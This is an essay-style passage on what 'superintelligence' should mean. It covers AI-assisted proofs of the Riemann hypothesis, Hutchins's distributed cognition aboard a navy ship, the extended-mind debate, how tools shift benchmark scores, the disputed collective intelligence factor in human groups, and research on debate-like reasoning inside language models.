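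Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't be an intelligent agent, since human brains manage it. But they say that making large models bigger won't turn them into agents, because the models only sample and generate text and have no conception of truth. They also expect a model to be most accurate in situations common in its training data and least accurate in new ones. Farrell and Shalizi repeated in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that treating large models as agents in the making is a "category error".

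If they are right, calling a language model superintelligent is as confused as calling a library superintelligent. A library contains more than any reader knows, but it cannot work out anything new.

### New mathematics as a test

Mathematics is a good test of this view because a proof of an open problem is new by definition, and a computer can check whether it is correct. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. In August Anthropic reported a result on the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture that all the interesting zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The positions of the zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros are on the line, and an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2 per cent. A proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis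 followed in October. This is the weaker statement that the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have worked through and explained that proof.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof are correct. Rubinstein separately checked all 175,187 files and found no errors, as reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

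*How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) outlines the argument. The hard part is proving an upper limit on certain sums over the prime numbers that holds throughout stretches starting as far along the number line as one likes. A zero to the right of the critical line would eventually push the sums over that limit, so there are none on the right, and a known symmetry then rules out zeros on the left.

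Some of this fits the cultural view very well. The limit on the sums relies on several large theories that human mathematicians built. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Anthropic likewise says that its August result drew on decades of earlier research. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the mathematician Tim Gowers made the same observation about the unit distance result but added that no human should get the credit for the solution.

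The prediction about new situations has done badly. Nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the training data contained none to retrieve or rearrange. The prediction may have done badly partly because developers also train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, which can make a model good at arguments that are rare in the text it learned from.

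Farrell and colleagues did allow for discovery, suggesting that models might find connections no person had noticed and serve as maps of "formerly uncharted territory". They could call the proof an impressive example, since it combines theories that human specialists usually keep apart. But Muthukrishna and Henrich explain much of human invention as the recombination of existing ideas, so recombination can't distinguish a cultural technology from a mathematician.

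A better defence is that Claude did not work alone. Quanta Magazine judges that the result, unlike other recent ones, needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. Lean and its library of definitions, which people built over many years, supplied the test of truth that Farrell and colleagues say models lack. But Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea. The number theorist Persiflage (2026), in the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, is unsure how much to attribute to Alpöge's skill and how much to better models and more computing power. People contributed less in some other cases. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. In those cases, a person chose the question but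 did not guide the work.

The cultural view is right about where the models' abilities come from, but it doesn't imply a limit on them. It explains human abilities in much the same way. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a checker can reject every false proof. No such checker exists for a foreign policy or a marriage, so success at proving theorems is weaker evidence of ability in those areas.

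The proof is also an exception to the usual ratchet, in which people understand an advance before they build on it. Alpöge admits that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and a version in ordinary prose was more than 250,000 pages long. Mathematicians can still use the theorem, and many published results no longer need to assume the Riemann hypothesis. But mathematicians will need to understand the method to adapt it to other problems. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein has used three AI systems to help draft a 265-page guide for human readers, in which he still takes thirteen steps on trust.

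## A ship's navigation team and thinking spread across people and tools

When people and machines work together on a mathematical proof, it can be hard to say which of them did the thinking. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins met the same difficulty in a more routine task, bringing a ship into harbour. In 1984 he was a civilian psychologist at a US Navy laboratory and an experienced yacht navigator, and he talked his way onto the bridge of a Navy ship. Hutchins (1995) writes in *Cognition in the Wild* that he set out to study how individuals think at work. He saw how much of the thinking was spread across the team only after his first period at sea.

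### How the team fixed the ship's position

Hutchins calls the ship the USS *Palau*, which is a pseudonym. One person usually navigates alone, but near land the work may be too much for anyone, as Hutchins (1993) explains in *Learning to navigate*, and a team takes over. Charles Bazerman (1996), in a review of the book for *Review Symposium*, puts the *Palau*'s team at up to ten people, who usually worked out the ship's position every three minutes. Each round, called a fix cycle, had four steps:

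1. Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, pointed telescopic sights at three landmarks on shore. A gyrocompass, a spinning device that finds true north, drove a scale inside each sight. The bearing takers read each landmark's direction from the scale in degrees.
2. They reported the numbers by telephone to a recorder on the bridge, who wrote them in a log and repeated them aloud.
3. The plotter set each number on a protractor with a long arm, laid it on the chart so that the arm passed through the landmark, and drew a line. The ship had to be somewhere on that line. Three such lines nearly met at a point, and the small triangle between them marked the ship's position.
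4. The plotter used the ship's course and speed to estimate where it would be at the next fix, and chose three landmarks for the bearing takers to use then.

The team needed landmarks whose lines would cross at steep angles, because when two lines cross at a shallow angle, a small error in either one moves the crossing point a long way.

Each person did a small part of this work. A bearing taker had to recognise a landmark and read out three digits at the right moment, but did not have to think about where the ship was. The plotter turned the digits back into directions but worked from the chart and log, not from the view. The gyrocompass supplied north, and the chart supplied the results of other people's surveys. Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* quotes Hutchins calling each step "a trivial task for the person who performs it". Done in the right order, the steps compute the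 ship's position. Senior members might understand all the jobs, but Bazerman notes that nobody was aware of everything going on at any one moment.

The instruments also changed what people had to work out. A ship that covers 1,500 yards in three minutes covers 30,000 yards in an hour. A nautical mile is about 2,000 yards, so the ship's speed is about 15 knots. An experienced navigator skips this calculation and divides the yards covered in three minutes by 100 to get the speed in knots. This shortcut doesn't work for a ship that covers 4,000 yards in seven minutes, but the navigator can lay a ruler across a printed chart with scales for distance, time and speed, and read off about 17 knots. Hutchins's encyclopedia entry *Cognition, Distributed* (2001) argues that such tools replace arithmetic with a task people find easier, such as lining up a ruler, rather than amplifying a person's arithmetic.

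Two lines are enough to give a position, so the third is there to expose mistakes. If a landmark is 4,000 yards away, misreading its bearing by one degree shifts the line by about 70 yards. Reporting 013 instead of 031 shifts it by more than 1,200 yards, which makes the triangle far too big. Hutchins says in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things* that a navigator's anxiety generally grows with the size of the triangle.

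Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, watched teams on several ships and found that they made errors at a surprisingly high rate but caught and corrected virtually all of them. One reason is that sailors begin with the simplest jobs, such as taking bearings, and move up towards plotting, so whoever comes across a mistake has usually done the job that produced it. Nobody seems to have planned this overlap. It made the team much more reliable than its members, and testing each sailor alone would not have shown that reliability.

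### The gyrocompass failure

On one trip into harbour, the gyrocompass failed. The sights then gave only a landmark's angle from the ship's bow, called its relative bearing, and the crew had to add four numbers to get its true direction:

$$\text{true bearing} = \text{compass heading} + \text{deviation} + \text{variation} + \text{relative bearing}.$$

The heading now came from a magnetic compass, so it had to be corrected for deviation, the error caused by the magnetism of the ship's steel, and for variation, the difference between magnetic north and true north.

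Suppose the heading is 35 degrees, the deviation 2 and the variation 14, and three landmarks have relative bearings of 40, 120 and 200. The true bearings are 91, 171 and 251. Working out each one from scratch takes three additions, or nine in total. The heading and its two corrections are the same for all three landmarks, so a person can add them once to get 51 and then add 51 to each relative bearing, which takes only five additions. Two people can also split the work, with one calculating the 51 and the other adding it to each relative bearing.

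*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes how the crew, starting without a plan for sharing the work, searched rather chaotically through different ways of doing the calculation and dividing it up. Eventually the team settled into a stable arrangement that, in retrospect, looked like just what a good designer would have produced. Some of it came from conscious thought, but the division of the mental work came from individuals adapting to what their own part of the job seemed to need. Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did.

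A milder claim is that the crew solved the problem in practice before any of them could have described the solution. Similarly, people who cross a lawn can wear an efficient path into the grass without anyone planning it, and nobody credits them with a group mind. Still, the crew's case shows that a team can acquire a useful procedure that an investigator would not have found by asking each member what he knew.

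### Distributed cognition and the extended mind

Hutchins explains this as distributed cognition, in which the team navigates as a unit with its charts and instruments. He treats thinking as creating, transforming and passing on representations, such as the numbers in a log or the lines on a chart, so a step can count as thinking whether it takes place in a head or on paper. Hollan and Hutchins say a process is cognitive because of how its parts work together, even if they are not all inside one brain. Hutchins even credits the team as a whole with memory, perception and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

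Graham Button's *Book Review* (1997) objects that Hutchins's account would still fully describe what the crew did if all the talk of cognition were removed. This is largely true of the fix cycle but less true of the gyrocompass failure, because treating the crew's work as a computation helps explain why some ways of sharing it were better than others.

In *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, Hutchins (2013) later defended a less ambitious version of distributed cognition, as a perspective that makes no empirical claims and so can't be proved or disproved by experiment. An investigator can study a brain, a sailor with a protractor or a whole team, depending on the question. That makes the view hard to refute, but it also can't be used to show that the team, rather than the plotter, really has the ability to navigate.

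In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the more specific claim that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. They imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so if she believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, then he believed it before he opened the notebook.

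Clark and Chalmers do not say this of every object that someone uses. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without checking. He also accepted each entry as true when he wrote it down, although they are less sure that this condition is necessary.

The two views differ over whether a mind needs a centre. Otto's extended mind still belongs to Otto, and the notebook is part of it because of how he uses it. No member of the *Palau*'s team uses the others the way Otto uses his notebook.

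### Does using a tool make it part of the thinking?

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reply that a thing can be closely connected to a thinker without being part of the thinking. They joke that, by Clark's reasoning, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also propose that thinking must involve something that has meaning of its own. Marks in a notebook fail this test, since they have meaning only because people agree on what they stand for. As far as anyone knows, they say, only processes in brains pass it. According to Blomberg, they would describe Hutchins's team as a naturally occurring computation but not as a thinker.

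Robert Rupert argues that counting tools as part of the mind explains nothing extra. Saying that Otto relies on a notebook predicts what he will do just as well as saying the notebook is part of his mind. Rupert also points out that notebooks and human memory behave differently. People who have learned one list of word pairs find it harder to learn a second list that pairs the same first words with new partners, because the old pairs interfere. Writing the first list in a notebook doesn't make it harder to record the second.

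Clark answers that nobody thinks the pencil does arithmetic by itself. A single neuron doesn't either, but neurons are parts of systems that do. The role a part plays in the whole is what matters. He also thinks Rupert's comparison sets too narrow a standard, since if we met Martians who never confused one list with another, we would not conclude that they had no memory.

Clark's reply is especially strong for AI, because a standard based on the quirks of human memory would exclude machines before anyone had tested them. The test that Adams and Aizawa propose might do the same, because philosophers also dispute whether a language model's internal states have any meaning of their own. But Clark's reply leaves open how large the whole system is, and a definition of superintelligence has to specify that.

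Both sides agree that Otto can find the museum with his notebook but not without it. An examiner can record both results without deciding where his mind ends, as long as the record shows whether he had the notebook during each test.

### One model, several scores

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published results of this kind for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by specialists in more than a hundred subjects. The tools were web search and the ability to run Python programs. GPT-5 pro is a version that uses more computing power on each question. The table shows the percentage of questions each version answered correctly.

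| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.8 | 35.2 |
| GPT-5 pro | 30.7 | 42.0 |

Newer models have done far better, but these four figures show how much a score depends on what is counted as the bearer. Tools added 10.4 percentage points to GPT-5's score, or about 260 questions, and the extra computing power added 5.9 points. If a definition had set the pass mark at 30 per cent (an arbitrary figure), GPT-5 would have passed with its tools and failed without them.

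The difference tools make also depends on the test. On the 2025 papers of an American school mathematics competition, GPT-5 scored 94.6 per cent without tools, which left little room to improve, and 99.6 per cent with Python.

Hutchins's point about rulers and arithmetic suggests that the 10.4-point gap comes from tools changing which skills GPT-5 needs, rather than amplifying its own ability. With Python, a model can write a short program instead of doing a long calculation. With web search, it has to choose good search terms and judge which pages to trust. The score of 35.2 with tools therefore partly measures different skills from the score of 24.8 without them. Hutchins accuses cognitive science of attributing abilities to what is inside a person when they belong to the person together with their surroundings. Anyone who quotes the higher score as a fact about the model alone makes the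 same mistake.

Clark and Chalmers's conditions give some guidance on which tools might count as part of an AI. The web fails at least one, because a sensible user doesn't trust every page without checking, so for GPT-5 it is more like a library than like Otto's notebook. A file of notes that a model writes for itself and rereads at the start of every task is a much stronger candidate, especially if the model can't otherwise remember the previous day's work.

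Hutchins instead draws the boundary where little information flows. A search request is only a few words long, while producing each of those words takes billions of calculations inside the model, so the search engine falls outside the boundary. The file of notes probably does too, although there is a good case for including it under Clark and Chalmers's conditions. The two theories can therefore give different answers about what belongs to the same AI.

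A company that uses GPT-5 is another possible bearer. Its staff might catch the model's mistakes, as the *Palau*'s plotter caught wrong bearings, or they might trust it too much and add mistakes of their own. Neither of GPT-5's scores predicts which will happen, because that depends on how the company organises the work. Hutchins makes the same point about groups in general, and other researchers have since tried to measure this effect.

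Whatever is being called intelligent has to be compared with something of the same kind, so a model with web search and Python should be compared with a person who has both, and a company that uses AI with one that doesn't. A report that "the AI" beat human experts may describe either of these comparisons, or an unfair one in which only the model had the tools.

### Choosing the bearer by definition

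A definition can state which bearer it means, such as a model together with any software it can operate without human help, at a cost of up to $100 per question. Informed people could then agree on whether a given system met the definition, even if they disagreed about Otto. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that people can adopt a standard to compare systems consistently without claiming that it is the only objective one. Hutchins's later view supports this, since he thinks the right unit depends on what one is investigating. But each choice of bearer leaves out something that people want "superintelligence" to cover.

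Testing the model alone is easiest, but the result is a poor guide to what the model will do in use, where it will nearly always have tools. A model that falls short of superintelligence on its own might be part of a superintelligent system, and someone could build that system later without changing the model.

Including tools fixes part of this but requires a rule about which tools count. If the model has email and a budget, it could pay a mathematician to answer the hard questions. Excluding human helpers prevents that, but a web page that a mathematician wrote last year gives much the same help. Any rule will be somewhat arbitrary, and scores will change as the tools change. Evaluators can manage this by publishing the list of tools with each score.

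If the superintelligence is a whole company, the definition covers the organization that sells products or designs weapons. But the company contains people, so it is unclear what "exceeds humans" means. A company of people with AI might far outperform every company without it, even if the AI could do very little alone. To find out how much the people contributed, someone would have to remove them and test what was left.

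The best choice depends on the purpose of the definition. To track progress in building models, researchers can keep the tools the same and compare one model with the next. To warn of danger, a definition has to cover the most capable arrangement of models, tools and people that anyone is likely to build. Evaluators can't test every arrangement in advance, and people may find a good one that nobody had thought of, as the *Palau*'s crew did.

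## Small groups and the collective intelligence factor

The *Palau*'s crew were good at fixing a ship's position, but Hutchins had no reason to ask whether they would also be good at planning a budget or settling a dispute. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether groups have a general ability, so that a group that does well at one task tends to do well at others. They put 699 people into 192 groups and tested the groups much as psychologists test individuals.

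In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours together. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed out a text. Each member had already taken an intelligence test alone. At the end of the session, each group played checkers against a computer.

All ten correlations between the five tasks were positive, and they averaged 0.28. In a factor analysis, the first factor, called the collective intelligence factor or c, accounted for 43 per cent of the variance, and the second accounted for 18 per cent. The size of c follows almost entirely from the average correlation, since five tasks that all correlate at 0.28 give a first component of 42 per cent.

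Across 40 groups, a group's collective intelligence (c) score correlated with its result at checkers at 0.52, while its members' average IQ correlated with that result at 0.18. The difference is uncertain because the sample is small. The 95% confidence intervals, about 0.25 to 0.72 for c and −0.14 to 0.47 for average IQ, overlap.

In the second study, of 152 groups of two to five people, the first factor explained 44 per cent of the variance in the groups' task scores. The final task was to design a building under a set of rules. When 63 people did this task alone, their IQ correlated with their results at 0.33. When groups did it, the members' average IQ did not significantly predict the results, but the group's collective intelligence factor, c, did.

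Across both studies, c correlated at 0.15 with members' average IQ and at 0.19 with the highest IQ in the group. It correlated at 0.26 with members' average social sensitivity, which Woolley and colleagues measured by showing them photographs of people's eyes and asking what each person was thinking or feeling. Among the groups that wore recording badges, those in which a few people did most of the talking had lower c scores (a correlation of −0.41). Groups with more women had higher c scores, largely because women did better on the eyes test.

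With fewer than 200 groups, chance could easily produce a difference between 0.26 and 0.15, so these results are weak evidence that social skill matters more to a group than intelligence. The eyes test is also an imperfect measure of social skill. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) point out in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* that scores on it partly reflect vocabulary. That might help explain why, in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, a follow-up by the original team, the test predicted c equally well in groups that communicated only by typing and never saw one another.

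Random assignment also gives IQ less chance to matter, because group averages vary less than individual scores. If individual IQs have a standard deviation of 15, the averages of randomly chosen groups of three have a standard deviation of $15/\sqrt{3}$, or about 8.7. Real organisations select their members, so a research laboratory and an amateur football committee may differ in average IQ by far more than two of Woolley's groups did.

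### Whether c is more than the members' IQ

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples, found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks, and concluded that the evidence for c was weak. In Woolley's first study, for example, a group's c score shared 74 per cent of its variance with the visual puzzles and 64 per cent with typing, but only 18 per cent with moral reasoning and 14 per cent with brainstorming.

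They also suggested two ways the correlations could arise without any group ability. First, groups may differ in effort. If ten out of forty groups are bored, those ten will do badly on every task, which makes scores correlate across tasks. Second, the same people do every task, so a group with clever members has an advantage each time. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the data do not support either explanation, though they agreed that researchers needed better measures of c.

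Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta made the strongest case for the second explanation in 2017. They tested 312 people in three studies and found that members' IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences in group IQ. Social sensitivity, turn-taking and the proportion of women had no significant effect. In Woolley's data, average IQ had a correlation of 0.15 with c, so it accounted for about 2 per cent of the differences in c.

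Part of this gap is statistical, because Bates and Gupta estimated the share for an underlying factor, which excludes measurement error. The choice of tasks probably matters too. Bates and Gupta gave their groups conventional mental tests, such as filling in missing letters, which depend less on coordination than typing a text together or agreeing on a shopping trip.

Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, found that group performance was strongly linked to members' IQ when individuals and groups did similar tests. In their 29 groups, members' average IQ correlated at 0.69 with the group's score on visual puzzles. Woolley's participants also did visual puzzles alone and then similar ones in groups, but the correlation was only 0.19. Both samples were small, though chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

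Two factors also fitted the data from the 29 groups better than one. The factors resembled fluid and crystallised ability in individuals, and neither was related to turn-taking, social sensitivity or the proportion of women. But even the two-factor model fitted poorly, so although the study failed to find c, it does little to show what should replace it.

An earlier review, *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), covers 19 samples. C appeared in all twelve samples from Woolley and her collaborators, but attempts to reproduce it failed partly or completely in the seven from other researchers. This split suggests that the result depends on how each side runs its studies, and the choice of tasks is the obvious candidate. One independent team found no c in groups that worked by text, but it used only three tasks. The original team used a longer battery with text-only groups and found a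 first factor that explained 41 per cent of the variance.

The review also compares how well c and members' average IQ predict a group's performance on a later task. The average correlation was 0.26 for c and 0.06 for IQ, but almost all the evidence for the 0.26 came from Woolley's collaborators, and the 0.06 rests on five samples. Three older meta-analyses of group performance, which did not use c, put the correlation with members' average IQ at about 0.28. On those figures, c predicts performance about as well in its supporters' studies as average IQ does in the wider literature.

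### The analysis of 22 studies

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the fullest reply to the critics, combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27 and the general factor explained 44 per cent of the variance, almost exactly as in 2010. The best predictor of c was how members worked together, followed by their individual skill and the make-up of the group. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the research, *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021), how members worked together was about twice as important as their individual skill.

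This makes it hard to dismiss the positive correlations as an accident of small samples. It does less to address the concern about independence, because all 22 studies were the team's own and about half were unpublished. Prediction also does not establish the direction of cause, since a group may share the work more smoothly because it keeps finding the right answer.

Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, studied the same 1,356 groups again and concluded that a single factor was too simple. A hierarchy with three factors (collective memory, attention and reasoning) fitted better, especially in established groups whose members had had time to learn how to work together. Research on individual intelligence had earlier made a similar move from Spearman's single factor to a hierarchy of abilities.

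The collective intelligence factor, c, also raises the same question about cause as g. If c emerges from memory, attention and reasoning, as Kommol and colleagues propose, it may summarise them without being a further ability that explains them. Two tasks might correlate because both need someone who keeps track of time, as in Thomson's theory of bonds, or because remembering well helps a group reason, as in mutualism. Like g, c only describes differences within a sample.

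The factor may not cover every kind of task, either. Blanchard and colleagues discuss a review in which Graf-Drasch and others found a single factor only for well-structured tasks, where a clear method leads to one right answer. On open-ended tasks, a group's performance had several dimensions. Many of the decisions that make people worry about superintelligence, such as how to run a company or fight a war, are open-ended.

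### Why discussion helps people reason

Even if c is only a summary, groups might still be able to do things their members can't do alone. The best evidence for this concerns logic.

In the Wason selection task, a person sees four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show, for example, A, K, 4 and 7. The person has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose A and 4, but turning over the 4 is useless because the rule allows any letter behind an even number.

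*Reasoning as a social competence* reports that about 10 per cent of people working alone solve the Wason selection task. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) collects results comparing individuals with groups. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil found that 9 per cent of individuals and 70 per cent of discussion groups solved the task. In later experiments, the rates for individuals and groups were 9 and 50 per cent in one, and 20 and 63 per cent in another.

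A majority vote could not have produced these figures, because most members would have voted for a wrong answer. One person who sees the point can, however, explain it to the others. If each person has a 9 per cent chance of solving the problem alone, a group of six contains at least one solver with a probability of

$$1 - 0.91^6 = 0.43.$$

If solvers always persuaded everyone else, about 43 per cent of such groups would succeed. A rate of 70 per cent suggests that some groups worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone. In the last experiment, with an individual success rate of 20 per cent, a group of four would contain a solver 59 per cent of the time. This is close to the 63 per cent observed, so that result doesn't need the same explanation.

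In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) offer a theory that predicts this pattern. They argue that the function of reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments others make. People reasoning alone mostly find reasons for what they already think. This hinders someone seeking the truth alone, but it is useful in a debate, where each side looks for weaknesses the other has missed. On this theory, testing people alone gives an incomplete measure of how well they reason, because it leaves out the exchange of arguments.

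The group results fit the theory but don't establish it, because a second person might catch mistakes whatever reasoning evolved for. Discussion also doesn't always help. Massolo and colleagues gave 239 Argentinian students arguments to judge as valid or invalid. On valid arguments, groups were right 81 per cent of the time and individuals 68. But on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, individuals were right about 61 per cent of the time and groups only about 50. When everyone already accepts the conclusion, nobody has much reason to attack the argument for it. A second study did not find that groups were worse on invalid arguments, but they were no better either.

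Blanchard and colleagues found gains for pairs on every test they used, but the size of the gains varied widely. On short arithmetic problems with a tempting wrong answer, students averaged 48 per cent alone and 70 per cent in pairs. On Australian geography, the average rose only from 71 to 75 per cent. A good argument can correct a mistake in arithmetic, but it helps less when neither person knows which of two states has more people. Beating the members' average is also a modest achievement, since a pair could do it just by deferring to the better member.

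### Kasparov against the World

In June 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, began a game on a Microsoft website against anyone who wanted to play. His opponents, called the World team, had a day to choose each move. Four young players, including fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, recommended moves, and people argued about them on a message board. The team then played the move with the most votes. More than 50,000 people took part. Kasparov won in October after 62 moves.

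The team had far more people than any group in Woolley's studies, plenty of time and several strong players, but it lost to one man. An argument about a chess position often can't be settled decisively, as it can in the Wason task, because nobody can calculate far enough to prove which move is best. The votes of people who had not followed the analysis counted as much as the votes of those who had spent all day on it, and adding more such voters doesn't make a team stronger.

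The game can also count as evidence that groups perform well. Kasparov would have easily beaten nearly all the voters individually, and he later said he had put more effort into this game than into any other. The World team played much better than its typical member, largely because of the people who coordinated its analysis. A smaller team with the same experts and no public vote might have played even better.

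### Two thresholds

A machine could exceed every individual human without exceeding groups of people who work together. Bostrom's phrase "the best current human minds" describes the first threshold if we read it as a comparison with individuals, and his civilization baseline is an extreme version of the second. These thresholds can be far apart. For example, a mathematics program might beat every mathematician individually and still lose to twenty who check and extend one another's work.

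This gap would exist even if Bates and Gupta were right and c were just the members' IQ in another form. Rowe, Hattie and Hester describe a study in which Kosinski and colleagues built imaginary groups out of people who had taken a puzzle test alone, and used the most common answer to each question as the group's answer. Individuals had an average IQ of 122, while groups of twelve scored 145. The members never spoke to one another, so the gain came from combining their answers and not from social skill.

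The dispute about c does affect how precisely anyone can state the second threshold. If members' abilities determined a group's performance, an evaluator could estimate that performance from the members' test scores. This seems to work for some simple tasks. *Solitary movement style predicts collective foraging while whom to follow emerges only* (2026) reports that, in short foraging and tracking tasks, once researchers knew the members' average traits, knowing how members were combined improved predictions of group performance very little. If Riedl and colleagues are right about more complex work, the same people could form a strong team or a weak one, and an evaluator could not tell which from their scores.

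A single, reliable c would solve much of this problem by letting an evaluator measure a few human teams on a few tasks and infer how they would do on others, but correlations between tasks of about 0.27 are too weak for that. At that level, a group's result on one task predicts only about 7 per cent of the variation in results on another. Even a full c score, which has a correlation of 0.26 with results on a later task, predicts about as little. A factor found in human groups also may not apply to groups of AI agents, which *Superminds Test* (2026) evaluates with methods based on Woolley's.

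A definition of superintelligence that uses human groups as its standard therefore has to describe the groups. "Better than any hundred engineers" could mean a hundred who vote on each decision, a hundred who argue until someone proves a point, or a hundred organised in the best way possible. The last is the most demanding standard, but nobody knows the best way to organise a hundred engineers. A machine that met this standard might later fail it if people found a better way to work together.

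## Teams of AI agents and debate inside a single model

People can also organise AI agents into groups, and some researchers expect the next great growth in intelligence to come from these groups. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) predict that eight billion people and eventually trillions of AI agents will work together in shifting combinations, with "intelligence growing like a city". They argue that the usual picture of superintelligence, one enormous mind that improves itself until it far surpasses everyone else, is almost certainly wrong. They also count the arrival of human language as an intelligence explosion, so the explosion they predict could take much longer than the one Good had in mind.

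The essay combines a claim about history, a claim about how current models reason and a claim about politics. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others.

Evans and colleagues argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new ways of connecting minds rather than from better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy that his accounts helped to run. The argument fits the last ten thousand years fairly well, but it fits the more distant past less well, because our ancestors' brains were growing too. Evans and colleagues also claim that primates' intelligence grew with the size of their social groups, but this is disputed. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and two colleagues found that diet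 predicted primates' brain size better than group size did.

A bigger problem with using this history as a forecast is that the Sumerians could not enlarge their brains, so they could improve only by organising themselves better. AI developers can connect many models, but they can also build a better one. The history shows that organisation can produce very large gains, but not that it will produce most of the gains when individual models can also improve.

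### Debate inside a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that this working resembles a conversation among several people, and that the resemblance helps explain why such models reason well. Evans and Agüera y Arcas took part in the study, and their essay relies on it.

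Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models and four ordinary ones. The most useful comparisons are between closely related models, such as DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model that shares its base. The researchers used another company's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four conversational behaviours in the models' written working: asking a question and answering it, switching to another approach, disagreeing with an earlier statement, and reconciling two views. After adjusting for length, R1's working was about 35 percentage points more likely than V3's to contain questions with answers, and about 21 points more likely to contain a change of approach.

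Gemini also estimated how many speakers each text seemed to contain. To check these estimates, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of real debates without the speakers' names, and its counts correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. But every debate had at least two speakers, so this check can't show whether Gemini would mistake one person changing their mind for several speakers. For example, someone doing a crossword might mutter "Could it be otter? No, too short", which contains a question, an answer and a disagreement.

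Kim and colleagues tested whether the conversational style helps by altering it inside a smaller model derived from R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of components, each of which tends to become active in recognisable circumstances. One component becomes active at words such as "Oh!", mostly in conversation. They strengthened or suppressed this component while the model played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

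The model solved 27.1 per cent of the puzzles when Kim and colleagues left the component alone, 54.8 per cent when they strengthened it and 23.8 per cent when they suppressed it. Strengthening it also increased all four conversational behaviours. The component clearly affects accuracy, but it is less clear that conversation is the reason. Kim and colleagues estimate that strengthening the component added about one disagreement per puzzle and suppressing it removed about 1.3, yet accuracy rose by 28 points in the first case and fell by only 3 in the second. Randomly chosen conversational components improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than components with no link to conversation.

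The strengthened model also compared its results with the target about six more times per puzzle, which is an obvious way to get better at Countdown. But Kim and colleagues estimate that checking and similar habits explain only about a fifth of the improvement. The rest must have another cause, which isn't necessarily debate.

Kim and colleagues' training experiments are more persuasive. They rewarded a small model almost entirely for solving Countdown puzzles, and it began to question and contradict itself although nothing rewarded it for doing so. In another experiment, they first trained one model on worked solutions written as dialogues and another on solutions to the same problems written in a single voice. After 40 steps of further training, the model that had learned from dialogues solved about 38 per cent of the puzzles and the other about 28 per cent. With a different small model,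 the figures were 40 and 18 per cent by step 150. But the single-voice example they print goes straight to its answer, so the dialogues may have helped by teaching the models to doubt and try again, which a person can also do alone.

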